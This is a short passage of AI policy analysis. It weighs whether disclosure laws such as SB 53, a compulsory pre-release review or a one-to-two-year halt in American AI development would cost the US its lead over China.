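Whether the claim is correct depends on the rule. It is almost certainly wrong about disclosure laws such as SB 53, which impose no waiting period and cost the largest developers very little. It could be right about a compulsory review before release, but only if the review is long. A thirty-day review would take up at most a quarter of a four-month lead, and less if the company keeps working on its next model. A halt to American development lasting a year or two, the extra time Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk, would be longer than most estimates of the lead. The claim is probably correct about such a halt, unless China also agrees to slow down or depends on American models far more than its engineers admit.
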